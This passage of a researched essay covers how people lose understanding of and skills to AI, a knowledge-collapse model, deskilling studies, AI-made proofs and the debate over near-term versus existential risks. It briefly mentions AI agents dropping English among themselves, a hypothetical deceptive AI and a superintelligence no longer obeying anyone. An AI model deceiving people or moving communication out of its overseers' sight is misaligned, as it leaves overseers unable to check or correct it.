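An older warning is that people can lose their understanding of the machine itself, which can happen before AI succeeds in any sense. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed machines that learn. One such program could already beat its own programmer at checkers. Wiener argued that automation leaves designers and operators without an understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. A machine may also work so fast that people grasp what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it, which he compared to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react.

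Wiener's point is partly about time. If a machine takes a thousand actions a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to see that something is wrong, the machine will have taken ten thousand actions by then, even if the supervisor later understands every one of them perfectly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading by programs that were nowhere near superintelligent was behind much of the movement, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

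One remedy is to slow the machine down or make it ask for approval. This often works, but people usually wanted the machine for its speed, and the competitive pressures behind gradual disempowerment discourage anyone from giving up that speed.

The enfeebled people Russell describes have a machine that serves them well, but Wiener doubted that such a machine was possible. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. The danger he described arises with any machine that acts quickly and that people can't easily interrupt. It also makes alignment harder, because people who can't follow what a system is doing will be slow to notice when it does the wrong thing.

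Modern AI has made this loss more ordinary. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, rather than writing the rules it follows, so nobody understands its inner workings even at the start. But a bank that replaces a written lending rule with a neural network loses its staff's ability to explain why they turned a customer down. This can happen without superintelligence, and long before the bank has good reason to trust the network.

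### How good advice could use up shared knowledge

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a mechanism by which individuals could get better and better answers while their society came to know less. They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how much risk she can bear. People usually acquire both together. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug to get her own system running also helps thousands of others if she posts the solution online.

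People make the effort to learn mainly to deal with their own situation. If AI tells them what to do, they have less reason to make that effort, and the general knowledge that came with it stops accumulating. Each person reasonably ignores their own contribution to general knowledge because it is too small to make any difference to them.

The model measures knowledge by *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of people's estimate. The more precise the knowledge, the closer the estimate is likely to be to the truth. In slightly simplified notation, X is the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares, Y is the precision of one person's knowledge of her own situation, e is her effort and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Then

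Y = p + e + A

where p is what she would know without trying. She has to make one estimate about the general question and one about her own situation, and an estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of that is

G(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1

where z is the precision and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. In the simplest case, she gains only if both estimates are right, so her expected payoff is

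G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

The last term is the cost of effort, and α determines how steeply the cost rises. The general knowledge that the next group of people inherits is

next X = 1 / (d + 1/(X + ke))

Effort adds ke to the stock of knowledge, where k reflects how well people pool what they learn. The world then changes by an amount d, as when new diseases or financial products appear, and some of the old knowledge becomes obsolete.

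The model becomes clearer with numbers. Let α be 2, p be 1, d be 0.5 and k be 10. These values are purely illustrative. For each level of AI accuracy, one can calculate where effort and knowledge eventually settle:

| AI accuracy (A) | Effort (e) | Right about the general question | Right about own situation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.149 | 71% | 72% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 64% | 85% | 0.55 |
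| 3 | 0.013 | 50% | 95% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 22% | 99.7% | 0.22 |

Without AI, people's chance of being right about both their own situation and general knowledge is 0.71 × 0.72, or about 0.51, and effort lowers their payoff by about 0.01. A moderately accurate AI improves people's knowledge of their own situation by more than it harms general knowledge, so they are better off. A very accurate one leaves them almost certain about their own situation but with almost no general knowledge.

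The payoff rises and then falls because the gains shrink while the losses grow. Moving from no AI to an accuracy of 1 makes people right about their own situation 13 percentage points more often. Raising accuracy from 3 to 8 adds less than 5 points, because they were nearly always right already, and lowers their chance of being right about the general question by 28 points.

People in this society might not notice the problem in time. If it went straight from no AI to an accuracy of 8, the first group to use the AI would inherit all the old general knowledge and get a payoff of 0.71, the highest yet. A study of that group would find that the AI was a great success. But the next group would get 0.61 and the one after that 0.54. The fourth would get 0.49, slightly less than people got without AI, and later payoffs would keep falling towards 0.22.

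### When knowledge collapses completely

In the example, general knowledge shrinks but doesn't vanish at any of these levels of accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues use *knowledge collapse* only for the case where general knowledge, once low enough, keeps falling by itself to zero. Whether this can happen depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, measured by the *elasticity* of effort, 1/(α − 1). This is roughly the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. Collapse is possible if the elasticity is above 4.

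To see where the 4 comes from, suppose general knowledge, X, is already low and falls to a quarter of its level. At such low levels, the chance of being right about the general question varies with the square root of X, so it halves. The reward for effort also halves, because knowing your own situation is useful only if you are right about the general question. But a smaller stock of knowledge takes less work to maintain, because the amount lost to change each period is roughly proportional to X squared and so falls to a sixteenth.

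With an elasticity of 1, as in the table, halving the reward halves effort. The remaining effort is far more than people need to maintain the smaller stock, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to a sixteenth, which is exactly the amount needed. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to one sixty-fourth, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks further and the reward falls again, until no knowledge is left.

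An elasticity of 4 means a strong response. If the reward for studying fell by 10%, someone who studied ten hours a week would cut back to about six and a half. Effort probably responds much less in professions that require years of training, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out for medicine.

When the elasticity is above 4, the model has a tipping point in AI accuracy. Below that point, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. The amount it needs to start with rises as the AI improves. Above the tipping point, every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with, and a small improvement in AI can cause a large drop.

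A government in the model would therefore want to stop AI from becoming too accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a policy of suppressing AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently adding noise to it. They also find that when a society pools knowledge extremely well, the best level of accuracy is a fraction 1/α of the critical level, and conclude that a sensible planner would stay away from the critical level. But an elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the best level is more than 80% of the critical one. A regulator who had misjudged the elasticity could easily exceed the critical level while aiming for the best one.

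A low elasticity rules out the trap, but general knowledge still declines as AI improves, and the payoff still approaches zero if AI accuracy increases without limit.

### What drives the result

These outcomes depend most on the assumption that advice about your own situation is worthless without general knowledge. That is true for an investor who has to interpret the advice herself, but much less so for a patient who takes the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. If AI can turn general knowledge into instructions that work, people could lose the knowledge and still get the benefit, at least until the AI is wrong or unavailable.

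The basic model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues then add a constant flow of discoveries from AI, which keeps knowledge from falling to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. They accept that AI can produce real novelty where a machine can check the answer, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proof. They also consider the case where better AI improves the pooling of human knowledge, and the main result still holds if that improvement isn't too fast.

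*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the assumption about AI discoveries and adds that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It also calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible, which seems right, since few governments could win support for giving people worse medical advice. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every group of people in the model is identical and that generations don't overlap. People in the model pass knowledge on only by accident, whereas real societies contain grandparents, who have time to teach and a reason to care what their grandchildren know.

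There is some evidence that the mechanism operates. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites research finding that public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% after ChatGPT appeared. But the drop in posts doesn't show that knowledge fell, because many of the missing questions may have been ones that somebody had already answered.

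The AI in this model fits poorly with the argument that comprehension loss comes after success. It gives good personal advice but is useless at discovery, so it is well short of superintelligence. Its users need to trust it only enough to follow its advice. A more capable AI that made discoveries would remove the trap. If the model is roughly right, shared knowledge is in most danger before capability success. After success, people might face a different loss, depending on the AI's discoveries without understanding them.

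### Programmers, doctors and students

Skills are easier to measure than a society's knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most of them junior. The programmers had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

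Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic sells AI for programmers, so it had little reason to want this result.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and they averaged about 33%. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and they averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. People chose their own methods, so the second group may simply have contained keener programmers. The trial also tested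 people a few minutes after a single task, and nobody knows how much of the gap would remain after a month at work.

The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned this by running into more errors and fixing them. People also need to be able to debug to supervise an AI that writes code, so using the AI may make them less able to catch its mistakes.

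While the programmers were learning something new, experienced doctors could lose a skill they already had, and the evidence on whether they do conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study included only procedures in which the doctors worked without the software. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. They therefore found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand, with a plausible range from 16 to 105.

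This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months; they may just have changed their habits.

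A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, so the software neither helped nor harmed them noticeably. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

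The two studies tested slightly different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss may therefore disappear once doctors work unaided again. That would be good news about the doctors' abilities, but hospitals don't usually take away software they have paid for. The Norwegian trial also had limited data on some doctors, since three of the seven inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

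AI can also train people. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so the result could reflect individual differences between them.

The largest set of studies comes from education. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), at Stanford, reviewed 52 papers that could separate cause from effect, 42 of them about students' use of AI. They found that students tended to learn more when AI explained things than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped or harmed consistently. In two American studies, college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests they took without AI. In several others, AI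 tutors and hint systems were no better than traditional materials. When researchers found that learning gains lasted, they had usually checked only days later.

On the negative side, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Walker and colleagues also describe a study of an online mathematics course. Students can easily paste a word problem into ChatGPT, but not a problem that depends on a graph. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising word problems than graph problems, and they did relatively worse on word problems in supervised tests.

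These studies show that people can lose skills by using AI that falls far short of full success, though they don't support a general claim that AI makes people less skilled. The colonoscopy software only highlights growths. GPT-4o was already an old model when the programmers' results came out, but it was reliable enough that some of them let it write everything. People hand over work when a tool saves them effort on the task in front of them, whether or not alignment has been solved.

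### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics is the hardest case, because a result there can be certain before anybody understands it. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17 million lines of Lean. To accept it, mathematicians have to trust the small core of the program that checks those lines. They also have to read the statement at the top and make sure its definitions mean what they should, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. But they don't have to follow the proof itself. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, and the reader would probably still not understand it.

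The Fields medallists' declaration reflects the view that this is a loss even though mathematics has gained a theorem. A famous problem is valuable partly because of the methods people invent while failing to solve it, and a sudden proof cuts this process short. It also reduces the incentive to keep working on the problem. A young mathematician might have spent ten years trying to be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but few will spend that long explaining why it is true once everybody knows that it is. This resembles the mechanism in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, with fame as the private reward and new methods as the by-product that everyone shares.

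On the other view, nothing has been lost. Nobody understood why the Riemann hypothesis was true before the proof, so the proof can't have taken that understanding away. Mathematicians can now study the proof and look for an explanation without worrying that the hypothesis might be false. Nguyen's village of mathematicians may take years to interpret it. Chess gives some reason for hope. Carter notes that engines now play in ways even the best players can't fully understand, but today's top grandmasters, who study with those engines, are stronger than any earlier generation.

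Chess may be a misleading precedent. People pay to watch humans play each other, so players still have a reason to become grandmasters. Universities and governments pay mathematicians partly for results, and they may not pay as much for explanations of results they already have.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose mathematicians understand all 1,000 theorems in some field. AI then proves 9,000 more, and mathematicians come to understand 500 of those. They now understand 50% more theorems, but their share of the field has fallen from 100% to 15%. Someone who cares about human insight can be pleased by the increase, while someone who worries about dependence on machines can be alarmed by the falling share.

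How alarming the second figure is depends on how people use the theorems. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on the checker. Someone who wants to adapt the argument to a new problem must either understand why it works or go back to the AI. It would be more serious if the first figure also fell because too few people still found it worthwhile to learn the old theorems. At the beginning of December 2026, the Riemann proof was only two weeks old, far too recent to show whether this will happen.

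The case is clearer on whether the loss requires success. It requires capability in the field, since proving the hypothesis took extraordinary mathematical ability, but it doesn't require alignment. If an AI that wanted to deceive everyone had written the same 17 million lines, the proof would be just as valid, provided that the checker was sound and people had examined the statement being proved. People were supposed to need trust in the AI before they stopped following its reasoning, but in mathematics they can rely on the checker instead.

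### Science without a proof checker

Most science has no equivalent of Lean. Carter expects AI to become much better at research without human partners than with them, as happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself chess in under four hours and beat everyone, and a human partner could no longer help. But chess has fixed rules, while a powerful AI scientist might change the concepts people use to describe the world. People took generations to absorb past scientific revolutions, and AI could compress one into months.

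AI systems might also stop writing for people. In January 2026, users registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AIs, and some of the agents stopped using English with each other. Carter admits this was much closer to slop than to science. But he thinks agents that developed their own conventions while working on shared research problems would produce science that humans couldn't read.

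Carter argues that people can't use discoveries they can't interpret, so the main risk is that valuable results go to waste. That would limit comprehension loss, since people can't come to depend on something they never use. But his own example of metformin suggests that people can use what they don't fully understand. Doctors don't fully understand how the drug works, but they prescribe it because long experience and clinical trials have shown that it is effective. Trials check drugs much as a proof checker checks theorems, but slowly and incompletely.

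A five-year trial can show that a drug saves lives over five years, but it can't detect a harm that appears in the twentieth year or in a kind of patient the trial didn't include. Someone who understood how the drug worked might predict such a harm. If AI produced hundreds of drugs that passed their trials for reasons nobody understood, people would be relying on conditions staying much as they were during the trials.

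Carter doesn't want to slow AI science down. He proposes building AI systems that explain discoveries and archives for AI findings. He also cites the philosopher Brandon Boesch, who thinks human curiosity can't be eradicated and that people will keep doing their own science whatever AI achieves. Russell's account of curiosity as a product of culture suggests that we shouldn't take this for granted.

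A researcher who can't follow a discovery can't easily tell a faithful explanation of it from one that is simple, satisfying and wrong, a difficulty that proofs don't raise. Messeri and Crockett's illusions of understanding would then be hard to detect, because the people under the illusion would be the ones judging the explanation. Researchers could test whether an explanation helps them predict new experiments, but they would have to rely on the AI's honesty for much of what such tests don't cover. So the best remedy may not be available until researchers solve alignment, though people can stop understanding AI-made science well before then.

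## The case for giving near-term risks priority

People are already losing skills to AI systems that fall far short of superintelligence, and AI causes other harms today. Many researchers think these harms should take priority over any danger that requires a more powerful AI. They can hold this view while accepting that the later danger may come, and without assuming that a future AI will take care of it.

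Two arguments support giving near-term risks priority, and people often make both at once. The argument from present harms is that these harms should come first because they are certain, they fall on people we can identify, and we can see whether a remedy works. The distraction argument is that talk of a later catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. A person can accept either argument without the other. Someone who thinks extinction is the graver danger could still admit that warnings about it have drawn some attention away from exploited workers. Someone else could put those workers first and welcome the warnings, because frightened politicians might regulate the companies that employ the workers.

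### Harms with known victims

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored the harm AI companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. ("Stochastic Parrots" is the informal name of their 2021 paper on large language models.) They wrote that the people harmed include immigrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies take for profit, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

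When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned about the dangers of advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that concentrating on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today. Six AI researchers made the same case a few weeks later in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*.

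Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems are already doing serious harm to people we can identify.
2. We know more about these harms than about later catastrophes.
3. People can test remedies for these harms and correct the ones that fail.
4. Problems with known victims, good evidence and testable remedies should come first.

Few people dispute that AI is already doing harm. The premise about evidence holds for harms that have already happened, but "near-term" usually also covers harms that people only expect soon. AI's water use is already a problem, yet Mittelstadt and Wachter admit that nobody can be sure how large it is, because the necessary data is not public. The extent of job losses is also uncertain. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to map the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. When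 guests disagreed about employment, which many people consider a more down-to-earth worry than existential risk, 48% of their basic disagreements were about forecasts, compared with 26% for existential risk.

The last premise is about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that some people think we owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and others think the worst off should come first. Being identifiable seems a weaker reason for priority than either. If a faulty medical system will kill one of a thousand patients next year, that patient's life matters just as much even though nobody can name them yet.

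Known victims, unlike possible future ones, have a complaint against somebody. Gebru and colleagues argue that responsibility lies with the people who build AI systems, not with the systems themselves. If a company has trained its model on an artist's work without paying, the artist can demand payment, and a court or regulator can order the company to pay. Such a complaint is a good reason to stop a particular company from doing a particular harm, but it is less useful for deciding how a research funder with no part in the harm should divide its budget.

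### What "near-term" mixes together

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the contrast between near-term and long-term problems has become too prominent, because it combines four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** do its effects come soon or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand it?
- **Extremity:** how large is the harm?

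Each dimension of the distinction between near-term and long-term is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another. One guide defines near-term issues by when society faces them, but long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI is. A current system whose effects last for fifty years doesn't clearly fit either definition.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a case of this kind. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to choose which benefit claims to check more closely, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay huge sums. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state was still compensating parents years later. The model only helped choose whom to check, and much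 of the harm came from officials' decisions and a harsh law.

The model could only score claims, so its capabilities were about as near-term as AI gets. Its effects began at once but will last for much of the parents' lives, and probably their children's. The harm was extreme for the families but never threatened humanity. Inquiries have now established what happened, but in 2015 a parent who suspected discrimination could not have proved it.

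The case also tests the premise about feedback, because parents complained for years before the government accepted that they were right. Feedback works when the people who receive it have a reason to act on it. Even so, the state could eventually stop using the model and pay compensation, which would not be possible after a catastrophe that left nobody in charge.

Unclear terms can also make people misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 Oren Etzioni answered warnings about superintelligence with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whose warning was the best known, had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on the medium-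 and long-term effects of fairly simple AI, partly because other researchers had neglected this area.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the distraction argument, comparing warnings about doom to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that the idea lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies use the subject to look responsible, while politicians use it to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems.

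Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from such statements:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today.
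3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the increase and the worry about existential risk, and that some of the money could help solve present problems.

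Worry about powerful AI may have contributed to the AI boom through the companies it inspired, even if newspaper stories about extinction did not. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what advanced AI could do in the wrong hands, and it went on to release ChatGPT. Nobody has measured how much such worry contributed to the boom.

Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about executives. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, but they did not predict the end of the world, and their industries usually played down their dangers. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be taking a strange risk by telling politicians that its product might kill everyone. AI companies also show little sign of consistently steering discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures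 in 2024, the chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. These examples refute the claim that politicians can think about only one kind of danger. But catastrophic risks may still have drawn attention away from present harms, since even a vetoed bill takes up months of legislators' time.

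The same problem affects evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction became more common. Suppose attention to present harms rose from 10 units to 15. If it would have risen to 20 without the talk of extinction, the talk reduced attention by 5 units even though attention went up. If it would have stayed at 10, the talk helped. We can't tell which happened from the rise to 15 alone.

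Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop an AI from seeking power. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and colleagues were attacking. The institute therefore has a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

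### Testing distraction in an experiment

The best direct test is in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated the risks.

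If warnings about extinction distract people from immediate risks, those who read the warnings should rate immediate risks lower. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed those ratings. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated about immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
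|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
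| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes goes in the direction the distraction argument predicts, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. That experiment's published figures imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely. Participants also still rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

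Reading a few stories about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments can't show that much, because participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics were complaining about years of coverage. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange for dangers on such different scales. The ratings may reflect general unease more than considered judgement.

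A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured concern, which isn't limited in the way money and time are. Participants could give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both, and a committee can't use the same afternoon for hearings on extinction and on benefit fraud software. The experiment also supplied the headlines, so it couldn't detect whether newspapers drop stories about biased software to make room for stories about extinction. To measure distraction in budgets and laws, researchers would have to track grants, staff and legislative time, and compare institutions that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not.

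Gilardi himself took a more modest view, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Brauner and Chan had already argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people should talk about both near-term and doomsday risks.

The tactical case for talking about present harms doesn't depend on the argument about distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares mostly about extinction might do better to talk about unemployment. But the topics that best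 persuade the public aren't necessarily the problems that most need work.

### The reply from scale and irreversibility

People who prioritize later dangers usually answer that those dangers would be vastly larger. Price's low bar for taking a risk seriously follows from this, but choosing between two ways to spend money requires a different calculation. Suppose a health service could certainly save 1,000 lives by spending $10 million on replacing faulty hospital software. With about eight billion people alive, spending the same money on preventing extinction would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in eight million. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller.

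The other part of the reply is that some losses are permanent. The Dutch government could compensate parents, and a company can retrain a biased hiring system. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligent AI does threaten human existence, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. People can keep reducing present harms by trial and error for decades, which they couldn't do after extinction. In that case, present harms being easier to correct is a reason to worry more about existential risks.

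Koçak and colleagues contrast two well-known researchers' views on this point, taken from separate interviews. Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that developers can add safeguards as they go, much as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. Roman Yampolskiy thinks a mistake with superintelligence would allow no second try. If LeCun is right, feedback will be available for advanced AI too, so people can safely leave more of the work until they have seen how each new system behaves. They will have to prepare without that feedback if Yampolskiy is right.

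### The counter-reply from uncertainty and tractability

Those who give priority to present harms can accept the arithmetic about extinction and still deny that anybody knows how to reduce the risk by the required amount. After a year, the health service can count how many patients died, but nobody can observe a change of one in eight million in the chance of extinction, or tell whether the chance rose or fell.

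The value of research on extinction risk depends heavily on how likely it is to lower the risk rather than raise it. Suppose a research programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only one in fifty million, which is worth 160 lives, while the hospital software would save 1,000. Such doubt about the programme's effect is plausible, as Nielsen's worry about alignment work shows. But with a 60% chance of helping, the same programme would be worth 1,600 lives. So the comparison can depend on a judgement about those odds that no experiment is likely to settle.

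Prunkl and Whittlestone read Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars in this way. Ng had added that people have never set foot on the planet, so they can't "productively" worry about the problem. This objection concerns what work can achieve, so it could be sound even if the danger were real. Researchers writing in The Conversation gave a related reason: humans can't understand superintelligence any more than an ant can understand human intelligence. If that were literally true, ignoring the subject for that reason would be alarming, and people might still be able to decide not to build such a system.

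The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan make a more practical version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that governments need a stronger justification for restricting people to prevent expected harm than to respond to harm that has already occurred. They also think restrictions on AI models would gain governments only a few months, because openly available models follow closely behind the best ones. Governments that wanted more time would need ever harsher rules.

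People who prioritize near-term risks would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Against biological attacks, for example, governments could screen orders for synthetic biology products more carefully and track who has access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, so governments can start without forecasting AI's abilities. Some can also be tested, since an inspector can place a suspicious order and see whether the supplier stops it.

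Kapoor and Narayanan's position only partly fits either side. They want work to begin now on attacks that may never happen, so they aren't simply putting present harms first, but they choose the work partly for its certainty and usefulness today. It's harder to identify equivalent work for a superintelligence that no longer obeys anyone. Better screening might block one of its plans, but a system far more capable than its opponents could look for another.

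### Which reasons people actually give

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues gives a rough count of how often people use these arguments. It covered episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and grouped the reasoning about existential risk. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

| Reason | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, climate change and other known threats deserve attention first | 5 |
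| Fear of doom leads to harmful rules and crowds out real concerns | 4 |
| The real danger is AI worsening present social and economic harms | 4 |
| Claims about AI doom are invalid speculation | 2 |
| Advanced AI is far off, or its timing is very uncertain | 2 |
| Complacency and denial are delaying work on safety | 6 |
| A failure of AI safety would allow no second chance | 3 |

Arguments over whether precaution is premature or overdue made up only about 15% of the reasoning the study catalogued on existential risk. Far more of it concerned whether superintelligence is coming soon and whether anyone could control it. One speaker who was pessimistic about AI also used the distraction argument, complaining that talk of a superintelligent uprising hides the damage everyday systems do.

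The study also suggests that the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts rather than values. Of the basic disagreements about existential risk, about 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts, and 11% what is good or bad. If this holds more widely, better evidence about AI could bring people closer together, whereas a dispute over duties to the living and the unborn might never end.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. The study covers guests of a single podcast, who are unlikely to include many of the gig workers or immigrants whom Gebru and colleagues wanted to bring into the debate. It also compared people who were optimistic about existential risk with people who were pessimistic. Two people could both worry about extinction and still disagree about whether a living person's suffering should come first, and this comparison would not show their disagreement.

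### When the later danger is not much later

Much of the contrast between near-term and later risks depends on a long gap between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone observed in 2020 that preparing for advanced AI looks more urgent to people who expect rapid progress, while those who expect slow progress think there is time to solve today's problems first.

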